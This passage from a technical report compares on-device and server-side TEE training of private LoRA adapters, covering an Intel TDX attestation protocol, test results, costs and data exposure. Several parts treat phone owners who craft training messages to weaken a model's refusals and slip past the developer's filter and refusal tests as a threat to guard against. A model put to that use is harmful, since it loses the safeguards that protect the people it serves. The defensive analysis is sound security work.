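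In the version of federated learning that Guo and colleagues tested, every participant and the central server run in TEEs and check each other's attestation. If each program's measurement included the other's expected measurement, neither program could be finished first. Guo and colleagues suggest including the server's list of acceptable participants in the server's measurement, but leaving the participants' lists out of the participants' measurements. A phone without a suitable TEE can't take part in this arrangement, but it can still check a server's attestation before sending its messages.

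### A private adapter on Intel TDX

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, from November 2026, tests how a server could protect an adapter and the questions put to it. It involves a company that owns the adapter, a client with private questions, and a cloud operator that neither wants to trust with its data. The exchange goes as follows:

1. The adapter's owner and the client each connect to the service and send a random challenge.
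2. The service hashes each caller's challenge with the connection's public key, the caller's role and the record of how the machine booted. The hash goes into a signed TDX report.
3. Each caller checks the signature, the processor's firmware status and the software measurements, then recomputes the hash.
4. The owner releases the key that decrypts the adapter, and the client sends a question.
5. The service decrypts the adapter, checks that it is the approved one and returns the answer to the client only.

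Either caller can refuse to send its secret. The researchers altered the program or its startup settings in two test boots, and the callers refused to send the key or the question, even though the altered program still reported its old name.

The service also links the approved adapter to the one that produces the answer by using the loader described earlier, which runs the same bytes it has checked. When the researchers replaced a base-model file after the check, this loader gave the correct answer in all 180 trials, while a loader that reopened the file gave a changed answer every time. They also compared answers with the adapter turned on and off, and all 144 pairs differed, so the adapter was affecting the output.

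In a timing test over 12 restarts of the protected machine, the service took 0.94% longer than the same model running without the service. Both versions ran inside TDX, so this figure excludes TDX's own overhead. In a separate test on 400 dialogues about hotels and restaurants, the two versions gave identical outputs. The service extracted the customer's requirements exactly in 60% of these dialogues, compared with 62% on an unprotected GPU, a difference that could be due to chance. A model given three similar examples in its prompt instead of an adapter did so in 14%. This suggests that retrieved records may be a poor substitute for adapters on phones that can't attest, though this model had only 600 million parameters and a larger one might make better use of the examples.

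The cloud machine's firmware status was "out of date", which a strict policy rejects. The researchers configured the verifier to accept it so that they could run the experiments. A cautious user would have sent no data, and couldn't have updated the firmware because the cloud operator controls it.

The researchers trained the adapter beforehand on public dialogues and did no training inside TDX. The service accepted that adapter and refused to load another. A service for a million people would need a separate certificate for each adapter and a way to keep one person's question from reaching another person's adapter.

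### From answering questions to training

The user of a training service would release the messages to the server after checking it. The developer could make the same check before releasing its filter or an unpublished base model to the server, which matters if another company runs it.

The server could then encrypt and authenticate the adapter with a key that only approved server programs can obtain, and return it as a sealed file that the phone could store but not read or change. The phone would send the file back at the start of each session, which would take less than half a second for 5.5 MB at 100 megabits per second. The server would keep no personal data between sessions, and the owner could remove the personalization by deleting the file. The file would need an expiry date, like the approvals for a protected loader.

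The owner couldn't load a different adapter into this service, whereas protected loaders on phones only partly prevent such swaps. However, the personalized model works only with a connection. If the server instead returned an adapter for the phone to run, the owner could still replace it with another.

The owner can still invent the messages. But training on a server makes it harder to search for a set that works, because the filter and the refusal-test prompts can stay off the phone and the developer can limit the number of training runs.

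A service can enforce such a limit without identifying the user. PCC issues its access tokens with blind signatures, which let a server check that a token is genuine without learning who received it. A training service could give each account two tokens a month, but it would have to record every token it accepted to prevent reuse. If each token could be reused as often as PCC's could in Dittmar and colleagues' tests, two tokens would allow four to ten runs.

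### Coverage, cost and exposure

| | Training on the device | Training on a server |
|---|---|---|
| Which phones qualify | Those with a suitable TEE, enough memory and recent patches | Nearly any phone with a connection |
| Who has physical access | The owner | The operator and data-centre staff |
| Who could gain from breaking the TEE | An owner who wants fewer refusals | Someone who wants other people's messages |
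| Whose messages a break exposes | One person's | Those of everyone whose training used the broken machine |
| Who supplies the computing | The owner's phone, over hours | The developer, in seconds or minutes |
| How a person can refuse | Turn training off, and nothing leaves the phone | Send nothing, because messages already sent can't be recalled |

In the earlier illustration, only 84 of 1,000 devices could attest their own training, whereas a server could serve almost all of them.

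The computing for one training run would cost about three cents, assuming a server GPU costs $3 an hour. Training a 3-billion-parameter model takes roughly 18 billion operations per token when the program recomputes intermediate results, so three passes over 400 texts of 512 tokens take about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ operations. A GPU that sustains 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in 37 seconds. About 14 such GPUs running continuously could train models for a million people once a month. Answering those people's questions afterwards would probably cost the developer much more.

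The main argument against servers is that they gather many users' private data in one place. Apple itself pointed out in 2024 that data kept only on users' devices has no central point of attack. Guo and colleagues make a similar objection to training in one central TEE, which has to protect everyone's data in a remote and possibly hostile place.

Suppose a million people each train once a month on a random one of 1,000 servers, and an attacker has compromised one server. It would expose about 1,000 people's messages every month. Over a year, each person's chance of using it at least once is

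1 − 0.999¹² = 1.2%

Random routing prevents the attacker from choosing victims, but training exposes far more of each victim's data than an ordinary request because it may use years of messages. Sending only new messages after the first run would reduce later exposure. A stolen attestation key could be worse because the attacker might use it to impersonate many servers. Apple's second root of trust and its hardware ledger are therefore important safeguards.

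Refusing is also harder than the table suggests. Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's software determines in the background whether to use PCC, and offers no setting to allow only local models. They conclude that turning on Apple Intelligence sends every email to PCC, but their own table shows that automatic email previews run on the device and that PCC handles only suggested replies and summaries the user requests. A training service could require the owner's approval before each upload and show how many messages it would send, but the people who wrote to the owner would still have no say in whether their messages left the phone.

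Server training suits a developer who fears that owners will tamper with their own devices, and it is the only one of the two options most outside developers could offer now. Device training has the stronger privacy case, because a failed TEE there exposes only messages the owner already has. An owner who does not want to weaken the model's refusals gains little from the developer's extra assurance, and would bear the server's added privacy risk mainly because other owners might cheat. A fair service would let that owner decline the upload and keep the ordinary assistant.
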